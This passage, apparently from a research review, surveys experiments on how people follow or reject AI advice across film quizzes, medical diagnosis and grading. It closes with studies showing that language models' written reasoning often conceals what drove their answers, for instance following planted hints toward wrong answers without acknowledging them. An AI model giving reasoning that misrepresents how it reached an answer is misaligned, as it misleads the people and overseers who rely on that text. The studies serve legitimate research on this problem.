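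These gaps are between groups and may not describe a typical person in either one. The same percentages could arise if some people accepted all the advice and others were good at spotting mistakes. People did vary a lot. Those who expressed more trust in AI followed more wrong advice, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed less.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Outside a test, people who aren't sure of an answer can often decline to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them leave any answer blank or write that they didn't know.

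The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that answered almost all of these questions wrongly. The researchers chose questions they expected the model to get wrong, so the results do not show how often people go wrong in everyday use. Several stronger models often got five of the six questions right. An advantage of the design is that people could not improve their results by trusting the AI. It isolates the effect of having an answer available, because any drop in "I don't know" responses came with advice that was nearly always bad.

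| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: on request, no pay for accuracy | 17% | 1% |
| 2: on request, pay for accuracy | 21% | 2% |
| 3: on request, no pay for accuracy | 32% | 2% |
| 3: on request, pay for accuracy | 41% | 8% |
| 4: shown automatically, no pay for accuracy | 35% | 1% |
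| 4: shown automatically, pay for accuracy | 39% | 7% |

People almost stopped answering "I don't know" in every experiment, whether they asked for the AI's advice or saw it automatically, as with the AI summaries at the top of search results. The starting rate of "I don't know" answers was lower in the second experiment, possibly because people rated their confidence after each question, which could have encouraged them to guess.

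When nobody earned money for accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2 percent correctly. Replacing "I don't know" with wrong answers would not have lowered the share of right answers, so the advice must also have led people to give up answers they would have got right. People with AI were also much more confident, with an average rating of 75.9 out of 100 in the second experiment, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

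In the paid groups, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". This made them consult the AI a little less. In the second experiment, they consulted it on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. Payment raised accuracy from 10 to 17 percent in that experiment and by five to seven percentage points in the next two. In the last two experiments, it also made people with AI somewhat more likely to answer "I don't know", but they still did so far less often than people without AI.

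Anyone could have avoided losing money by answering "I don't know" to all six questions. At the rates in the second experiment, the average person without AI would lose about 8 cents in total, and the average person with AI would lose about 38 cents. Larger sums might have made people more careful.

Marcoccia and colleagues did not test what happens when the advice is usually right. People might stop saying "I don't know" in that case too, but they would often give a right answer instead.

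### Do people learn from repeated failure?

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people who repeatedly get bad advice from an AI assistant become more cautious only if someone tells them the advice was wrong (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*).

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer.

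In the first two experiments, the last question was one that the person was unsure about, and the assistant was right about half the time. In the third, it was the question that the person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong. The table compares people whose assistant had been right on all four earlier questions with people whose assistant had been wrong on all four.

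| Last question | Switched after four right answers | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person unsure, learned the correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| Person unsure, did not learn them | 90% | 89% |
| Person sure and right, learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Person sure and right, did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four failures in a row had no detectable effect on how much people relied on the assistant, and the ten-point difference in the bottom row could be due to chance. With feedback, people relied on the bad assistant much less. But when they were unsure of their own answer, 61 percent still switched to the assistant's, even though it had been wrong every time they had used it. The instructions had warned them that the assistant might not always be correct.

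People without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, arguments for a wrong answer persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for a right one. Yet they did not become warier of the assistant. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

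People were better at telling true arguments from false ones when they were confident in their first answer. Across all four experiments, people who were 90 percent confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true argument against their answer than a false one. For people who were 50 percent confident, the difference was only about one point. This is a problem in everyday use, because people mostly ask for advice when they are unsure. High confidence also didn't reliably mean that people were right, since 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

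The assistants in these experiments were set up to mislead people, whereas an ordinary chatbot usually gives wrong answers by accident, and accidental errors might be easier or harder to catch. Even participants who had talked to the always-wrong assistant thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. The results also may not apply to someone who uses the same assistant at work for months, because participants earned nothing for correct answers and most were students who had five short conversations in one sitting.

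### Why people accept wrong advice

Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may affect the same person. Marcoccia and colleagues say their results can't separate the effects of trust in the AI, the ease of giving a ready-made answer, and the way fluent text changes people's sense of what they know.

Anchoring on a number one has just seen was a suspected cause of errors in the apartment-price experiments, though they did not establish how much it mattered. It can't easily explain the results of Jones and colleagues, whose participants had already recorded their own answers. In their third experiment, 17 percent of people who saw only a message stating the supposedly correct answer switched, compared with 42 percent of those who had a conversation, even though both groups had the same answer to anchor on. The comparison is not a direct test of anchoring, however, because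 the questions had two possible answers rather than a range of numbers.

The same comparison is the best evidence for the effect of **fluent wording**, since the researchers randomly assigned people to a conversation or a bare message. But a conversation contains arguments as well as fluent sentences, and a person may reasonably give more weight to an answer that comes with reasons. In the fourth experiment, AI advisors persuaded people 83 percent of the time, and human advisors 65 percent. The AI's messages were about four times as long and contained more mathematics, analogies and flattery. When the AI's first message flattered the user, the odds that the user would later agree were about 2.5 times as high. This is a correlation, and nobody has yet varied the flattery while keeping the argument the same.

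A record of being right matters less than one might expect, because people trust the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, before it had any record. After four right answers the figure was 90 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. In a fairer comparison, which adjusted for how often the AI was arguing for the truth, the figure rose from 74 to 90 percent, but the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data. They conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls when people see evidence of failure. People may have already seen chatbots give right answers in their own use, which would explain the high starting point, but the experiments did not measure this.

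The maze experiments and other studies give good evidence that the effort of checking matters. Paying participants reduced their reliance on wrong advice in Marcoccia's experiments, as did pay combined with feedback in Shaw and Nave's. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who claimed expertise in the subject were not. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. A 30-second limit did not reliably change how often people followed the chatbot, but when Shaw and Nave combined their three experiments, people under time pressure were less likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one.

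Saving effort can't be the whole explanation, though, because writing "I don't know" takes no work and was also the safest choice in the paid film quizzes. People who gave the AI's answer instead must have thought it was probably right, as their confidence ratings also suggest.

### When it makes sense not to check

Accepting advice without checking it can be a sensible decision. A check is worth making if

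share of advice that is wrong × share of mistakes the check catches × cost of a mistake

is greater than the cost of the check. Suppose an assistant is right 95 percent of the time, a check takes three minutes and catches four out of five mistakes, and each uncaught mistake wastes half an hour. A check then saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.2 minutes on average, so it isn't worth three minutes. It would be worth making if the assistant were wrong more than 12.5 percent of the time. It would also be worth making if a mistake cost ten hours, because it would then save 24 minutes on average.

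Checking can also introduce errors. If the person wrongly rejects 5 percent of the right answers, and each wrong rejection also wastes half an hour, she loses 0.95 × 0.05 × 30 = 1.4 minutes per answer. That is more than the 1.2 minutes she gains, so she would do better not to check even if checking took no time.

Signal detection theory leads to a similar conclusion about Shaw and Nave's first experiment. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally costly, the best threshold lies below the halfway point by

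ln(right answers per wrong answer) ÷ gap

For an assistant that gives two right answers for every wrong one, this is 0.69 ÷ 0.62, or about 1.1 standard deviations. People set their threshold almost exactly there, as they should with such an assistant. The one they used was right only half the time, but they couldn't have known that in advance. People this bad at recognising mistakes should accept even more of a better assistant's advice.

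To decide which answers to check, a user needs to know the error rate for the kind of question she is asking. An assistant that is right 95 percent of the time overall may be wrong about nearly every minor detail in a film. If she relies on the overall rate, she will skip checking the answers most likely to be wrong.

### When people reject good advice

Older research found the opposite problem. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, reported five studies in which nearly 2,400 people could base a cash bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. In the first study, participants used facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how well business students had done compared with their classmates. Some first saw how the model performed on 15 past students, some made their own forecasts for 15 students and saw the results, some did both, and some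 did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts for ten more students or on their own.

The model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, because they had seen it make mistakes. The same thing happened when people forecast how American states ranked in airline passengers, even though the model's error was only about half of theirs. Across the five studies, 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and even they tended to choose it less often than people who had never seen it perform.

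People judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, seeing the model perform lowered average confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale. Average confidence in themselves was 2.47 among people who made forecasts and saw their own results, and 2.70 among people who did neither, a difference that could be due to chance. In the fourth study, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Those who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it, so attachment to one's own opinion does not fully explain the effect.

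This kind of under-reliance may also hurt businesses. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms. Many of them did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors. Firms that use algorithms may differ from the others in other ways, so the survey doesn't show that the algorithms reduced errors.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people give more weight to advice if they think it comes from an algorithm. In one of the paper's six experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and could then revise their guess. The true weight was 164 pounds. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took the average of those guesses.

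The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human label, so someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the human label. Both groups moved too little, which shows that people can prefer an algorithm to a human advisor and still rely on it too little. People should usually move halfway toward advice from one other person who is about as good at the task, and they should have moved more than halfway here because the estimate was the average of 415 people's guesses.

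The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest, because they differ mainly in whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies, people who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human. In their own photograph experiment, nobody learned how accurate the advice was. In the experiments with consistently wrong assistants, people likewise relied heavily on the AI until feedback exposed its errors. A mixed record also seemed to reduce the AI's persuasiveness more than that of human advisors. The AI persuaded 90 percent of people after four right answers but only 55 percent after two right and two wrong, compared with 51 and 45 percent for human advisors. However, the AI had more trust to lose, and the human advisors often explained even right answers badly.

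People in Logg's experiments preferred an algorithm's estimate to another person's, but this preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professionals who make forecasts regularly, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

The subject of the advice also seems to matter, but the pattern is not simple. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research showing that people prefer not to use algorithms for medical decisions and are generally hesitant to use them for tasks that seem subjective. But they also note that millions of Americans use dating sites that rely on algorithms to find potential partners. Logg and colleagues likewise found that people gave more weight to an algorithm than to other people when predicting something as subjective as whether one person would find another attractive.

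## Do experts notice faults that others miss?

Experts resist wrong AI advice better than beginners in some experiments, but even the most experienced follow a lot of it. In the Michigan trial, a biased model lowered hospital clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Experts are also poor at noticing when a system they use starts to fail, and they sometimes discount correct advice.

### How much experience helps

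The clearest test of experience comes from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, they saw a rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the system a good record, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

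| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would have seen almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms. Dratsch told the radiologists' society RSNA, in *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, that he had expected wrong suggestions to sway less experienced radiologists but was surprised that they also swayed the most experienced.

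Beginners were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated the danger. On the researchers' measure of this bias, beginners scored 4.0, moderately experienced radiologists 2.4, and very experienced radiologists 1.2.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI in this experiment was simulated and made 12 errors in 40, far more than systems in clinical use make. The ratings also had no effect on any patient's care. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so at work. It also doesn't show how they would have rated the mammograms unaided, because it compares those that had right suggestions with those that had wrong ones. Part of the fall in accuracy may come from losing the help that right suggestions gave.

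Sánchez describes a smaller study that did include unaided readings. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 breast screening cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI. The AI had only failed to mark these cancers, but the readers seem to have looked less critically at what it left unmarked. The researchers had deliberately chosen a set of cases with many AI errors.

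Experience may protect readers better against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 percent of these scans as unremarkable without the marks, but only 23.3 percent with them. The figure fell from 60.0 to 46.7 percent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3 percent for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from 30 readings, so if the groups were equal in size, only three readers were very experienced.

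Doctors with specialist training also seem to resist wrong advice somewhat better than other doctors. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases with advice, which was wrong in two cases. Of the radiologists, 28 percent got both of these cases wrong, compared with 42 percent of the other doctors, and 28 percent got both right, compared with 17 percent. If the remaining doctors in each group got one of the two wrong, radiologists misdiagnosed about 50 percent of these cases and the other doctors about 62 percent.

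Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who got both cases wrong "susceptible" and those who got both right "critical". Two cases are too few to sort individuals this way. If every radiologist had a 50 percent chance of getting each case wrong, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter both right, which is close to what happened. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who was susceptible, although radiologists with more years of experience made more accurate diagnoses overall.

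Using AI may also weaken the skills that experts need to catch its mistakes. Sánchez discusses a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, who looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The study had no control group, so the season or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the difference.

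### A system that gradually fails

A doctor who uses an AI system for months has to judge its individual suggestions and also notice if it starts to malfunction. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced doctors.

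Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, looked at two pictures of each sound, and classified it as normal or abnormal. An AI system also classified each one. The instructions said that the system had been 96 percent accurate in earlier testing, but the researchers had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with pictures of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken.

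Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half first gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Making people commit to an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, and the researchers expected it to help people catch the AI's mistakes.

Participants classified 81 percent of the first ten recordings correctly and 58 percent of the last ten. On the last ten, people who saw the AI's answer first were right 65 percent of the time, and people who decided first were right 52 percent of the time. The AI was wrong on all ten of these recordings, and each had only two possible classifications, so every mistake agreed with the AI. Over-reliance was therefore 35 percent in the first group and 48 percent in the second.

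The participants did correct some of the AI's mistakes. On the last 30 recordings, they were more accurate than the AI, but less accurate than people were before they saw its answers. Few realised the system was getting worse. After the experiment, six of the 48 (12.5 percent) mentioned the decline unprompted, and 18 (37.5 percent) reported it when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Deciding first did not help with this either. Eight people in that group reported the decline when asked, compared with ten in the other.

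### Why deciding first did not help

In the group that decided before seeing the AI's answer, people's first answers were about as accurate on the last ten recordings as on the first ten. They already had the mismatched pictures when they gave those answers, so the pictures alone can't explain the fall in the group's accuracy. Accuracy fell when people changed right answers to match the AI's.

Writing down an answer reveals a disagreement with the AI but not who is wrong. Suppose a doctor is right about 75 percent of recordings on her own and believes that the AI is right about 96 percent. If their mistakes are independent, then

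- she is wrong and the AI is right on 0.25 × 0.96 = 24 percent of recordings
- she is right and the AI is wrong on 0.75 × 0.04 = 3 percent of recordings

If the AI is right 96 percent of the time, it would be right in eight disagreements out of nine, so she should usually switch to its answer. If it is actually right only half the time, she is right in three disagreements out of four and should usually keep her own. Someone who still believes the 96 percent figure will give up right answers because switching seems justified.

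The doctor could notice the fault by counting how often she disagrees with the AI. She would disagree on about three of the first ten recordings and seven or eight of the last ten. But she would see the same rise if the recordings had become harder or her own judgement had become worse.

The participants seem to have at least partly blamed themselves. In the group that decided first, people became less confident in their first answers over the experiment, even though those answers did not become less accurate. The drop in confidence was detectable by the third set of ten recordings, but the drop in trust in the AI was detectable only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI's.

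The evidence that confidence fell faster than trust is fairly weak. Over the whole experiment, people's confidence in their final answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the AI fell by almost the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03. Trust ratings varied more from person to person, and the researchers collected them only after every fifth recording, which may have made an early fall in trust harder to detect.

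It is also unclear whether deciding first did any harm. Individuals varied so much that chance could explain the 12-point gap between the groups on the last ten recordings.

The experiment has other limits. The AI went from nearly perfect to always wrong within 40 recordings, whereas a real malfunction might be subtler or come and go. Everyone got the four sets in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results. The participants worked in a quiet room with no patient to examine, and nearly half had no professional experience. Experience made no detectable difference, but with only 11 experienced doctors, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

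A system used in hospitals can perform badly for a long time. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, researchers later compared its warnings with the records of 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who sees one patient's alert at a time cannot easily work out either figure.

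### When experience with patients misleads

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback made ordinary users warier of a bad assistant. Doctors also get feedback, because they see whether their patients recover, but their own choices affect what they see.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors, with an average of 13 years of experience, to treat imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as not very sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 percent of the patients who got the drug recovered, compared with 20 percent of those who did not get it.

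The doctors generally trusted the labels anyway and had difficulty learning from the results. A doctor who believes the labels will give the drug to fewer "insensitive" patients, which makes the labels look right. Suppose 70% of patients recover with the drug and 20% without it, and she treats 27 of the 30 patients labelled sensitive and 15 of the 30 labelled insensitive. On average, 19.5 patients in the first group will recover (27 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.2), and 13.5 in the second (15 × 0.7 + 15 × 0.2). The difference arises only because she treated fewer people in the second group. To discover the fault, she would have to compare only the patients she treated, who recovered at the same rate in both groups.

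In a second experiment, the drug did nothing for either group, and doctors failed to realise that too. Withholding a useless drug does not reduce recoveries, so something else must have misled them. Vinas and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how well a treatment works when they give it often and see many recoveries.

An earlier study by the same team found similar mistakes among anonymous internet users, although it did not describe the labels as coming from AI. Medical training apparently gave the doctors little protection against these mistakes. But they had no symptoms or medical histories to examine, so they could not use most of their medical knowledge.

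### Training doctors to use AI

Teaching doctors about AI might make them better at catching its mistakes. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output.

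Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional sources and diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the model's unmodified advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice for three of the six cases. Three physicians then scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

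Doctors given unmodified advice averaged 84.9 percent, and doctors given the flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases averaged about 28 points. The flawed advice also made doctors 18 points less likely, after adjustment, to put the right diagnosis first.

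The trial shows that wrong advice can do considerable harm even after doctors take a course like this one. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the course may still have reduced the loss.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the harm resembles the harm from any inaccurate information. A doctor who reads a mistake in a textbook or hears one from a colleague may also make a worse diagnosis. The trial can't test this objection, because all the advice came from ChatGPT. To test it, researchers would have to give doctors the same wrong advice and randomly assign them to be told that it came from a language model or from a human expert. If doctors followed the advice more often when they thought it came from AI, some of the harm would be specific to AI.

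Gaube and colleagues had already made that comparison for X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made both groups less accurate, and the label made no detectable difference. This supports Zwaan and her co-authors, at least for short pieces of advice. The result may not carry over to chatbots, because they can also produce arguments for their answers and replies to questions, which made wrong answers more persuasive in the experiments on ordinary users.

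The radiologists in that experiment rated the advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label did not reduce the advice's influence on their diagnoses. A hospital that asks its specialists whether they trust a system may therefore learn little about how much they rely on it.

### The same grade from a person or an AI

Another experiment with labels found that AI advice can have extra influence on experts, but only in one direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's work already graded 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI system had.

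The grade was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four right answers out of five and deserved an 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right answer and deserved a 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were right, so they could work out the fair grade with simple arithmetic.

The researchers measured what they call the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

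In the harsh version, a teacher who left the grade at 5 had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1. The table gives the average gaps.

| | "A colleague gave this grade" | "An AI system gave this grade" |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh grade (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient grade (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected a harsh grade less when they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the remaining gap was 0.30 points, or 22 percent, larger under the AI label than under the human label, after adjusting for differences such as the teachers' age, subject and region. Without the adjustment, the difference was 0.20 points, or 14 percent. For lenient grades, the small difference between the labels could be due to chance.

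Whether teachers thought they were correcting a machine or a colleague, though, their grades were still far from fair. On average, they were off by about half of the original three-point error for harsh grades and more than 60 percent of it for lenient ones. Most of this remaining error appeared under both labels, which again fits the argument that people handle wrong information badly whatever its source.

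The extra deference to harsh AI grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or considered themselves good with technology. But the estimates for these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so the differences may not be real. If the difference for technically confident teachers is real, schools may be wrong to expect them to be the best at supervising AI. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

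The reason teachers deferred more to a harsh AI is uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how able and responsible the teachers thought the grader was. However, they asked about this only after the teachers had given their grades, and the teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both versions. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students at all but, like the radiologists, they sometimes followed it despite their doubts.

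### When experts reject right advice

Participants in the heart-sound experiment also made the opposite error of rejecting the AI's correct answers. On the first ten recordings, the AI was right 90 percent of the time, but participants who had its answers were right only 81 percent of the time. Even if they accepted its one wrong answer every time, they must have rejected at least 9.5 percent of its right ones.

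Larger studies have found that doctors give AI advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to judge how likely various conditions were from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's estimates and sometimes without. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the patient's medical history and test results did.

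The radiologists moved toward the AI's estimates, but gave those estimates too little weight. This alone would still have left them better off, because moving a little toward useful evidence is better than ignoring it. But the researchers found that the radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, when both came partly from the same X-ray.

Suppose a patient has a 50 percent chance of having pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The radiologist sees the shadow, and the AI reports 75 percent because of the same shadow. The AI's report adds no new evidence, so the chance is still 75 percent. If the radiologist treats the report as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by 3 again and gets 9 to 1, or 90 percent. If she gives the AI half the weight she gives herself, she multiplies by the square root of 3 instead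 and gets about 5.2 to 1, or 84 percent, which is still too high.

The two mistakes together can make an accurate AI useless or harmful. In the experiment, the AI's estimates helped when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, but did harm when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident.

Family doctors make similar mistakes. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish doctors to assess imaginary patients who might have urinary tract infections, before and after seeing a test result. Some doctors read that the result came from an AI system, and others that it came from a dipstick, a common urine test. The two were equally accurate, but doctors changed their estimates 41 percent less in response to the AI. About a third largely ignored the AI result. Those doctors worked at clinics that used less technology, but otherwise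 practised and prescribed much like their colleagues.

Doctors who did use the AI treated positive and negative results as equally informative, although they weren't. Like the radiologists, they also counted the same evidence twice when they saw the AI's prediction alongside a signal that added nothing new. As a result, they prescribed more antibiotics with the AI than with the dipstick. The 41 percent figure uses a familiar test as the benchmark, not the ideal response, so some of the gap could come from doctors trusting dipsticks too much.

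Doctors have also performed worse with a language model's help than the model did alone. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4, an early OpenAI chatbot model, had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

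Experts benefit more from AI in some other tasks. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists who used AI in breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and had 44 percent less reading to do. As with the mazes, the difference may depend on how easy the advice is to check. Sánchez suggests a radiologist can quickly inspect a marked spot on a mammogram, whereas checking a language model's diagnosis may take almost as much reasoning as making one.

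## Can people judge a language model by the reasoning it writes?

Many language models write step-by-step reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. For example, if someone asks for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres, a model might write that it needs the third side, that 5² + 12² = 169, that the square root of 169 is 13, and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

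Models often solve hard problems better when they write out their reasoning. A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so once it has written an intermediate result such as "169", it can use that number in the next step.

A model's written reasoning seems to show how the model works because it resembles the steps a student writes out in an exam, and it is much easier to read than a heat map or a feature score. Researchers often assume that it does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. They estimated that 21.7 percent of the papers depend on the text being a true account of how the model works. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

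People can judge a model by the reasoning it writes only if that reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer and readers understand the text in the way the model uses it. A reader who misjudged which sentences mattered would be misled even if the text recorded every influence on the answer.

### How the text and the answer can come apart

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information flows from the prompt to the written reasoning, and from there to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, information goes directly from the prompt to the answer. The written reasoning may still look plausible, but it does not represent the computation behind the answer.

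Barez and colleagues illustrate this with the triangle. If the prompt also contains the false statement that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, a model may copy that sum into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning where the sum came from. The text can also contain a mistake that does not affect the answer. A model might write that the third side is 16 and then, a few lines later, add 13 instead and get the right perimeter. The written steps give 33, so the 13 must have come from some computation that the text leaves out.

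Researchers have also observed this inside a model. Lindsey and his co-authors, who traced the "Texas" step in the Dallas experiment, gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Barez and colleagues report that the model wrote a derivation ending in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4.

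### How often the text leaves out a hint

Few people can trace a model's internal activity, so most studies of faithfulness use planted hints. The best-known is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, adapted their design as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
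3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent.

Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and the text acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. In the other 3,115, a reader would have seen an argument for a wrong answer with no sign of what had prompted it. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended on the hint but had little to do with the model's size.

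| What the hint claimed | Texts that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent for faithfulness in Young's test and 39 percent in Chen's. Young thinks the difference probably reflects his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The new figures therefore do not show that models have become more faithful since 2025.

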